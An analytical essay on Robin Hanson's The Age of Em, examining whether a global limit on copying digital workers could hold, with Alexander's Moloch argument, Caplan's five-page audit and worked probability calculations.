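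It is also unclear what counts as a special effort. Governments already routinely license doctors, restrict immigration and set minimum wages, and a cap on copies might seem just as ordinary. Hanson's scenario even relies on some successful government, since courts enforce contracts and protect the property of retired humans.

Hanson could answer that these institutions survive competition. Enforcing contracts attracts business, so the practice can spread between countries without a treaty. Limits on copying would need nearly every country's cooperation from the start, because a country that adopted them alone would fall behind. This is a much better reason to assume contracts without copying limits than a general rule against predicting special efforts. It also needs its own evidence, including how quickly countries would fall behind and whether they could defend themselves.

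### How a baseline turns into a prediction

Readers can easily forget the condition that a forecast depends on. Hanson states his method in a few paragraphs and then describes the results for hundreds of pages, including, according to Slate Star Codex, two pages on the swear words of the far future. Such detail can make a scenario feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

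In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher figure, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them is alone.

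Researchers also favor competition because it is easier to analyze. An economist can calculate wages from costs if many clans compete, but if a singleton sets wages, they depend on what its rulers want, which economists have little ability to predict. More studies will therefore assume competition even if a singleton is equally likely.

The Bayesian Investor review of *The Age of Em* defends studying the easier scenario first. It considers a variant in which slightly altered emulations of bonobos are more intelligent than humans, and concludes that Hanson's scenario is probably worth understanding first because the variant is harder to analyse. This order is sensible if someone eventually studies the harder cases. When Hanson proposed his next project in 2015, he replaced emulations with AI built from ordinary software tools but kept the assumption of many independent actors. He said that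 this covered a "non-trivial fraction" of the interesting cases, which is a modest and reasonable claim, but much weaker than saying it covers the most likely one.

### Alexander's argument that competition erodes values

Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) gives a more general reason to expect coordination to fail. People are competing for something, and one of them gains an advantage by sacrificing something else they all value. Those who make the same sacrifice prosper, and the rest die out. Everyone then has about the same relative position as before but is worse off, and the process repeats until there is nothing left to sacrifice.

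One of Alexander's examples, retold in Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month but pollutes the water, which costs every farm $1 a month. If all of them pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone installs one, each farm earns $700. But a farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. If all the farmers reason this way, they all earn nothing again.

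In his essay, Alexander names four things that have kept such races from reaching the bottom. Societies sometimes have resources to spare. Bodies have physical limits, so even a slave owner has to let slaves eat and sleep. Companies need to please customers and workers, and politicians need to please voters. Finally, people sometimes coordinate.

Copying digital workers would weaken the first three limits on competition. A growing population would use up the spare resources, and an employer could replace a tired worker with a copy recorded after a good night's sleep. If companies sold mainly to other companies, they would have less need to please people. That would leave coordination, and in a passage Hanson quotes, Alexander predicts that it "will not be nearly up to the task".

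In his review of Hanson's book, Alexander takes this logic further than Hanson does. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars and replaces its workers, its inventor and its chief executive with machines. Banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated factories. The economy keeps growing although nobody benefits from it. Alexander sees Hanson's emulations as an intermediate stage between today's economy and this one. He expects employers to give them the equivalent of permanent stimulants, and perhaps to control the parts of their brains that produce pleasure, until they can think of nothing but work.

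If Alexander is right, continued competition would eventually destroy Hanson's society of recognisably human workers. Hanson writes that he isn't very surprised to find this fear of competition among non-economists, but that he was surprised to find it in Caplan, a fellow economist. He treats Caplan's and Alexander's views as the same worry, so his reply to Caplan, that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, applies to Alexander too. But today's workers are weak evidence about minds that employers can redesign.

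### What ordinary cooperation can do

Nintil argues that Alexander underestimates cooperation because he treats people as wholly selfish. Most real dealings are repeated, so people who cheat lose their partners' trust. Rival companies also find ways to stop competing. PayPal and X.com merged on equal terms in 2000, and makers of television picture tubes formed a cartel to wind down production as demand fell. People, unlike evolution, can also foresee a danger and prepare for it.

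These examples work well for problems like the lake, where one cheat does little damage. If 50 of the 1,000 farmers never use a filter, the rest still earn $650 a month. But cheats who ignore a limit on copying can multiply. If 50 of 1,000 equally large clans ignored the limit and doubled in size each year, they would outnumber all the others within five years. The other 950 clans could protect wages only if they could stop those 50 from growing.

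Nintil also observes that humans escaped the Malthusian trap as a side effect of innovation, without agreeing to, though escape would be much harder for workers who can be copied.

Alexander thinks competition could end if a superintelligent AI, much more powerful than all of humanity, imposed its own order. Such a singleton could arise without any treaty. In his book, Hanson compares the idea of one AI rapidly improving itself and taking over to a comic-book plot. Alexander objects on Slate Star Codex that this is no stranger than a civilisation of emulations that rises within a year or two.

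Hanson was confident that emulations would come first partly because of informal conversations with AI researchers, whose answers implied that human-level AI was two to four centuries away. AI has progressed far faster since then. This weakens his case for emulations more directly than his case against a sudden takeover. But a forecast of many competing agents holds only if there is neither a successful treaty nor a single dominant machine.

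### How long the absence of coordination could last

A simple calculation shows how much the assumption depends on the length of the forecast. Let h be the chance each year that lasting global coordination forms. The chance that it is still absent after t years is

(1 − h)^t

| Chance of forming each year | Still absent after 2 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 90% | 37% |
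| 1% | 98% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.6% | Practically zero |

Nobody knows the annual chance that an authority able to impose such a limit on the whole world will emerge, but 1 per cent is a plausible rough guess. If something hasn't happened in n years, Laplace's rule of succession puts its chance of happening next year at 1/(n + 2). The United Nations has existed for 81 years without such an authority emerging, which gives 1/83, or 1.2 per cent. Counting from 1800 instead gives about 0.4 per cent, so the answer depends heavily on the starting date. The chance could also jump during a crisis.

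Hanson expects the age of emulations to last only a year or two of human time, and assuming no coordination looks very safe over such a short period. The assumption looks much weaker over the thousands of years that matter for space colonies or for forecasts of the long-run standard of living.

But the short duration helps only if nobody has established coordination before the emulations arrive. Hanson's book put their arrival roughly a century away. If the chance of a global authority forming were 1 per cent a year, there would be a 63 per cent chance that one already existed when the first emulation started work. If digital workers were ten years away, the chance would be about 10 per cent. The assumption of no global coordination is therefore more plausible for an era that is brief and starts soon.

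Coordination might also collapse. Suppose it forms with a chance of 1 per cent a year when absent and collapses with a chance of c a year when present. In the long run, the share of time without coordination is

c ÷ (0.01 + c)

If c is 0.1 per cent, the world is uncoordinated about 9 per cent of the time. The figure is 50 per cent if c is 1 per cent, and 83 per cent if c is 5 per cent. Even rare gaps in coordination could matter a great deal. If the number of copies doubled every month, it would grow about 17-million-fold during a two-year gap, given enough hardware, and whoever restored the limit would have to deal with a population that nobody had planned for.

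Fast minds complicate the argument that the era will be too brief for global coordination to form. An emulation that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human experiences 2,000 years in two calendar years. If coordination has a 1 per cent chance of forming in each experienced year, the chance that it never forms in that time is about two in a billion. For coordination to be as likely as not to form, its chance per experienced year would have to be about 1 in 2,900.

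Emulations could negotiate at that pace. A message to the other side of the Earth would seem to them to take a minute or two, which would hardly hinder diplomacy. But building inspection sites or moving weapons would still take calendar time, so politics might speed up far less than thinking does. If politics ran only 50 times as fast as now, two calendar years would be equivalent to a century of politics at today's pace, and the chance would again be 37 per cent.

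Faster politics would also make agreements collapse sooner. If the chances of an agreement forming and collapsing rise by the same factor, the world reaches its long-run balance earlier, but the long-run share of time without coordination doesn't change. Fast minds therefore make it hard to defend the assumption by arguing that too few years would pass for coordination to arise, but they don't show that coordination would prevail.

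Hanson's own views suggest one reason emulations might be better at global coordination than humans. *Long Views Are Competitive*, a post on Overcoming Bias, attributes people's neglect of the distant future partly to the fact that a child carries only half of a parent's genes. Hanson predicts that our descendants will take much longer views. A copy starts out identical to its original, so a clan might care about its distant copies far more than people care about their great-grandchildren. It might use that foresight to negotiate a limit or, closer to what Hanson expects, to prepare more thoroughly for competition.

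### What experts expect

There seems to be no survey of experts on how likely a lasting global limit on digital workers is. The closest evidence comes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

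The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, whereas a digital worker might feel nothing. It covered only minds whose capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly a life can go, is at least roughly equal to a human's. The median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible in principle, and a 20 per cent chance that somebody will have created one by 2030, rising to 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. The estimated chance that anyone ever creates one was 73 per cent.

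Subtracting the 73% chance that digital minds are ever made from the 90% chance that they are possible leaves about a one in six chance that they are possible but never made. This estimate is rough because the answers come from separate questions, and it covers every obstacle, including catastrophes as well as bans. Still, these experts apparently didn't consider a permanent worldwide ban very likely. A limit on the number of digital minds could still come after the first ones exist.

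Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, respondents' median estimates also implied that digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. That forecast is hard to reconcile with a strict global limit in those years. But respondents expected companies to lead production, and expected it to be concentrated in a few powerful countries, above all the United States and China. An agreement between those two governments might therefore cover most digital minds at first.

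Caviola and Saad asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good, not whether it would happen, and respondents leaned slightly in favour. People who think digital minds are especially likely or important were probably overrepresented in the sample, and Caviola and Saad advise caution about the numbers.

When the forecasters wrote, they knew of no government or international body with a plan for digital minds. The Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety that 28 countries and the European Union agreed in 2023, doesn't mention digital minds and isn't legally binding. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but only on those who supply or use AI in the European market, and it doesn't cover digital minds either.

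## Which predictions about an emulation economy depend on the assumption

Most of *The Age of Em* concerns subjects other than wages, including how fast emulations think, where they live, how they organise their work and what becomes of humans. If a limit on copying held everywhere, some of its predictions on these subjects would fail along with the wage forecast, while others would hardly change.

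In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that living standards will eventually be near subsistence "without strong regulation from a universe-spanning government". In the chapter summaries on the book's website, he writes that many legal systems could govern copying, and that the rest of the book mainly depends on most emulations filling jobs worth a few times the cost of their hardware. Strong global coordination could prevent that. One way to test whether a prediction depends on this assumption is to ask whether it would still hold if an emulation's work were worth fifty times the cost of its hardware.

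### Ten predictions and where they come from

The table lists ten of the book's main predictions and the premises each depends on most. "Cheap copying" covers whatever follows from a mind being a file on a computer, including the cost of running it. A subjective hour is an hour as the emulation experiences it.

| Prediction | Hanson's version | Main premise |
|---|---|---|
| Wages near hardware cost | Within a factor of about four | Free entry |
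| Small wage differences | Almost no extra pay for talent | Free entry |
| Few originals | About 1,000 people supply most workers | Cheap copying, free entry |
| Long hours | Perhaps 12 hours per subjective day | Free entry, self-owning workers |
| Fast minds | Typically 1,000 times human speed | Cheap copying |
| Copies for short tasks | Most emulations at any moment | Cheap copying |
| Dense cities | Most emulations live in a few huge cities | Cheap copying |
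| Fast growth | The economy doubles in about a month | Cheap copying, free entry |
| Competing clans | Clans negotiate pay and answer for their members | Self-owning workers, rivalry between groups |
| Humans as retirees | Humans lose their jobs and live on investments | Cheap copying, free entry |

Long hours follow from low pay. Suppose hardware costs $1,000 a year and an emulation earns $1,100 a year for working 12 hours a day. If its pay is proportional to its hours, it must work about 11 hours a day to pay for its computer. If the same work paid $50,000, less than 15 minutes a day would cover the computer, though the emulation might still choose to work long hours because it enjoyed its job.

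The case for fast minds doesn't depend on pay in this way. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a subjective hour of thinking costs about the same at any speed, and *The Age of Em* assumes this holds from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. Hanson settles on about 1,000 times human speed partly because minds at that speed can still meet anywhere in their city without noticeable delays. In *Variations*, a later chapter, he adds that typical speeds may slowly fall as cities spread out and signals take longer to cross them.

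He also wants careers to end before the jobs change. At 1,000 times human speed, a century-long career takes about five weeks, roughly the time in which he expects the economy to double. If the economy doubled only every 16 years, a mind running at seven times human speed could finish the same career within one doubling. Fast minds would still be affordable if growth were slow, but there would be less reason to run them at 1,000 times human speed.

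Hanson calls copies made for short tasks "spurs". They skip sleep and leisure, which cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but what they learn on the job is lost when they end. A passage from the book, quoted by Slate Star Codex, explains why many tasks would take about an hour. Human performance falls by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of mental work and recovers by 1 per cent for each minute of rest, so people need a short break every hour or two.

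In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines an emulated plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last 20 years. Every day, 1,000 copies of him each did a two-hour job, and only one continued to the next day. Over 99 per cent of the plumber's running time was therefore work, although every copy remembers mostly leisure. The time saved on rest depends on how brains tire, so the saving would exist at any wage. The practice also requires somebody who is willing to let 999 copies end each day, or who has the power to end them.

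The prediction of dense cities follows from travel costs and the speed of light. According to Hanson's *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), doubling a city's population today raises output per person by about 10 per cent and traffic congestion costs by 34 per cent. Emulations could meet in virtual reality without moving, so they would keep most of the gain and avoid most of the congestion. They would still have to live close together, because a conversation feels natural only if signals arrive faster than the speakers can react. At 1,000 times human speed, that limits the distance between them to about 15 kilometres.

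Fast growth requires labour that multiplies as fast as machines. Hanson bases one estimate on today's factories, which take about one to three months to make as many machines as they contain. A factory could double that quickly only if new workers arrived to run the new machines. In an industrial economy the workforce doesn't grow that fast, so extra machines add less and less. In Hanson's growth model, labour that grew with the supply of computers gave growth of 45 per cent a year. With his other figures unchanged, labour that didn't grow at all would give about 3.5 per cent.

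The prediction that humans would lose nearly all their jobs depends on how similar emulations are to humans. Hanson told MIT IDE that people and ordinary machines can both keep many jobs because they are good at such different things. Emulations are so similar to humans that if they are much better at some jobs, they are probably better at most. Whether humans then live comfortably depends instead on who owns capital and whether humans' property stays safe.

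### The predictions under four regimes

The test below compares four simplified worlds:

- **Free copying.** Emulations own themselves, and anyone may add a copy. This is the book's main case.
- **A binding cap.** A worldwide limit on the total amount of thinking holds pay at $50,000 a year. A mind at 1,000 times human speed uses up its allowance 1,000 times as quickly. Each clan has a fixed share that it can't sell.
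- **Human ownership.** Humans own all emulations, and competing owners may copy them without limit.
- **A singleton.** One authority controls copying everywhere, and nobody knows its aims in advance.

The markings are judgements about the most likely effect, and some of them could change with the details of a law.

| Prediction | Free copying | Binding cap | Human ownership | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
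| Wages near hardware cost | Survives: copying continues until pay meets cost | Reversed: pay is 50 times hardware cost | Survives as a price: owners still undercut each other | Undetermined: rulers choose how many minds exist |
| Small wage differences | Survives: talent is no longer scarce | Weakened: less able minds can cover their costs | Survives as a price: owners can copy talent | Undetermined: rulers may set pay |
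| Few originals | Survives: the best minds fill the jobs | Weakened: less able clans keep their shares | Survives: owners copy the most profitable minds | Undetermined: rulers may want variety |
| Long hours | Survives: workers can't afford much leisure | Weakened: workers can afford leisure | Survives: owners decide | Undetermined: rulers may limit hours |
| Fast minds | Survives: speed costs nothing extra | Survives: though perhaps well below 1,000 times | Weakened: owners may slow minds down to supervise them | Survives: running costs are the same |
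| Copies for short tasks | Survives: they save hardware | Survives: they save licensed time too | Survives: owners need no consent | Undetermined: rulers may forbid ending copies |
| Dense cities | Survives: fast minds need close neighbours | Survives: same reason, with fewer minds | Survives: same reason | Survives: same reason |
| Fast growth | Survives: though a month may be too short | Reversed: labour can't grow with capital | Survives: owners can reinvest | Undetermined: rulers choose |
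| Competing clans | Survives: many clans sell the same work | Weakened: a successful clan can't expand | Reversed: owners organise the work | Weakened: rivalry moves into politics |
| Humans as retirees | Undetermined: their property may not be safe | Reversed: a human can live on $50,000 | Survives: humans own everything | Undetermined: depends on who rules |

The three predictions that depend least on the assumption of subsistence wages are dense cities, fast minds and copies made for short tasks. They are based on signal delays, computing costs and the saving from not paying for rest, which are much the same whoever sets wages. Predictions about pay, hours and clans are more sensitive to the assumption because they depend on who may add workers and who keeps the proceeds.

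Hanson's growth forecast doesn't fit this pattern. It requires permission to run as many workers as the factories can support, even though he derives it from a technical quantity, the speed of factories. A worldwide cap on the number of workers could hold growth close to its present rate even if every technology in the book were available.

Whether a few clans do most of the work depends on whether clans can sell their places under the cap. Suppose the best lawyer earns $50,000 under the cap and an average lawyer, who does half as much work, earns $25,000. After paying $1,000 for hardware, the average lawyer keeps $24,000, so he can go on working. But his place would be worth $49,000 to the best lawyer's clan. If clans could sell their places, he would probably sell, and the best clans would again do most of the work.

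How much the cap raises wages also matters. A cap that raised pay to $5,000 would put wages only slightly above Hanson's upper figure of four times hardware cost. Emulations could afford some leisure, but humans still couldn't live on the wage, and much of the book would remain a reasonable guide even though its forecast of subsistence wages was somewhat wrong.

Unlike a cap, human ownership would leave most of the economic predictions intact but undermine much of what Hanson says about emulations' private lives. He predicts that they will tend to be married and religious, because productive people today tend to be. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) calls talk of their love lives and religiosity "silly", because he expects owners to copy robot-like people.

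In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that his scenario would remain relevant even if working emulations earned only 10 per cent of world income soon after they appeared. That seems right for their wages, which depend on the cost of adding another emulation, not on their share of the economy. But his argument concerns how much work is left for emulations to do, so it does not show that the scenario would survive a limit on copying.

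### Caplan's five-page audit

There is no real emulation economy to compare the book's predictions with yet, so the closest thing to a systematic check is an audit by Caplan, which followed from his argument with Hanson over slavery. Caplan had claimed that if people copied the most robot-like humans and treated the copies as slaves, at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong. Hanson thought docility mattered little for most of the book, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

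Caplan used a random number generator to choose pages only from the parts on economics, organisation and sociology, and got pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he quotes 23 passages from these pages and responds to each. The table counts his responses, giving every passage equal weight.

| Page | Main subject | Passages | Accepts | Questions or rejects | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
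| 189 | Growth and innovation | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 216 | Cities | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 241 | Workers in mass markets | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 304 | Identity | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 336 | Humans | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 23 | 7 | 15 | 1 |

Caplan accepts that an emulation economy would grow much faster than today's (p. 189), by which he means a few extra percentage points a year. He also agrees that copying whole teams would help productive firms displace others. Hanson expects less product variety, while Caplan expects more because the customers would be very rich humans. Caplan also asks why innovation would consist mostly of many small improvements if nearly all the innovators were copies of a few people.

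On page 216, Caplan doubts that emulations would be safer from crime and disease than humans are, since computer viruses might trouble them as germs trouble us. He also points out that telecommuting has done little to make cities larger. The telecommuting objection is fair for emulations running at human speed. But at 1,000 times that speed, an emulation in London would seem to wait at least 37 seconds for a reply from New York, so fast minds would have a reason to live close together that human telecommuters lack.

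Most of his objections to pages 241 and 304 come from his view of emulations as docile property. He sees no reason for them to form clans, because they would belong to their owners' teams. He thinks they would be disturbed only by doing a bad job, would rarely disagree and would have little personality "in a human sense". He says he would need a lot of background reading to understand the passage about teams that share parks and other large spaces.

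On page 336, Caplan agrees that humans with no assets or other support would probably starve. He calls Hanson's comparison of humans with retirees "basically right" if emulations are robot-like, but not if they are as human as Hanson supposes. Hanson describes humans as outsiders to the emulation economy, and Caplan replies that chief executives take part in their firms without following the details. Caplan also rejects the prediction that humans' share of wealth will shrink, because in his scenario emulations own nothing.

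Caplan wasn't sure how to score all this, but concluded that he was now "more inclined to say Robin's only 80% wrong". Hanson counted 63 per cent from the same remarks and attributed half of those objections to seeing emulations as literally robot-like. The table's count is close to Hanson's. Caplan questions or rejects 65 per cent of the passages, and eight of his 15 objections rely at least partly on docile emulations. Two more assume that humans own or control them. Without the half that rests on docility, Hanson's figure would fall to about 31 per cent.

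In this small sample of five pages, the share of passages that Caplan questions or rejects ranges from 50 per cent on page 241 to 80 per cent on page 304. If the pages are a fair sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average over those three parts of the book is about 50 to 80 per cent. That interval includes Hanson's count and, at its upper end, Caplan's revised figure, but it excludes the original claim of at least 90 per cent.

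This range measures how often Caplan would disagree with Hanson, not how often Hanson is wrong. Caplan had already criticised the book in public, and nobody else scored the same pages. He also left out the part on physics, where docility should matter least, so his figure for the whole book would probably have been lower. His method also gives a remark about brand loyalty the same weight as the prediction that humans will all retire.

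The audit barely covers wages. None of the 23 passages states that emulations' pay would fall to near the cost of their hardware. The closest is the claim that few humans could earn wages in competition with emulations, and Caplan agrees with it. He also never objects that governments might limit copying. A critic who expected a worldwide cap on copying would have objected to the rapid growth described in the same pages, and perhaps accepted much of what Hanson says about identity.

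### The arithmetic of a conditional forecast

A prediction that depends on an assumption may still come true if the assumption fails. Suppose some detail of the book is 70 per cent likely if nobody limits copying and 20 per cent likely if somebody does. If the odds of a limit are even, the detail's overall probability is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

Some details depend on the assumption more than others. The table compares a detail that depends heavily on it with one that depends less, perhaps about cities, which is 70 per cent likely without a limit and 60 per cent likely with a limit. All of these probabilities are invented.

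| Chance that nobody limits copying | Detail that depends heavily on this | Detail that depends on it slightly |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 63% |
| 50% | 45% | 65% |
| 75% | 58% | 68% |
| 90% | 65% | 69% |

Readers who disagree completely about the odds of global coordination can therefore agree about cities, but not about wages.

Details that share an assumption also tend to come true or fail together. With ten details like the first one, linked only by the assumption, an average of seven come true if nobody limits copying and two if somebody does. The overall average is 4.5, but the actual number would usually be well above or below that. The chance that at least six come true is about 43 per cent, compared with 26 per cent if each had an independent 45 per cent chance.

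Because of this link, early results would also help predict later ones. If the first detail came true, the probability that nobody had limited copying would rise from 50 to 78 per cent, and the probability of the second detail would rise from 45 to 59 per cent.
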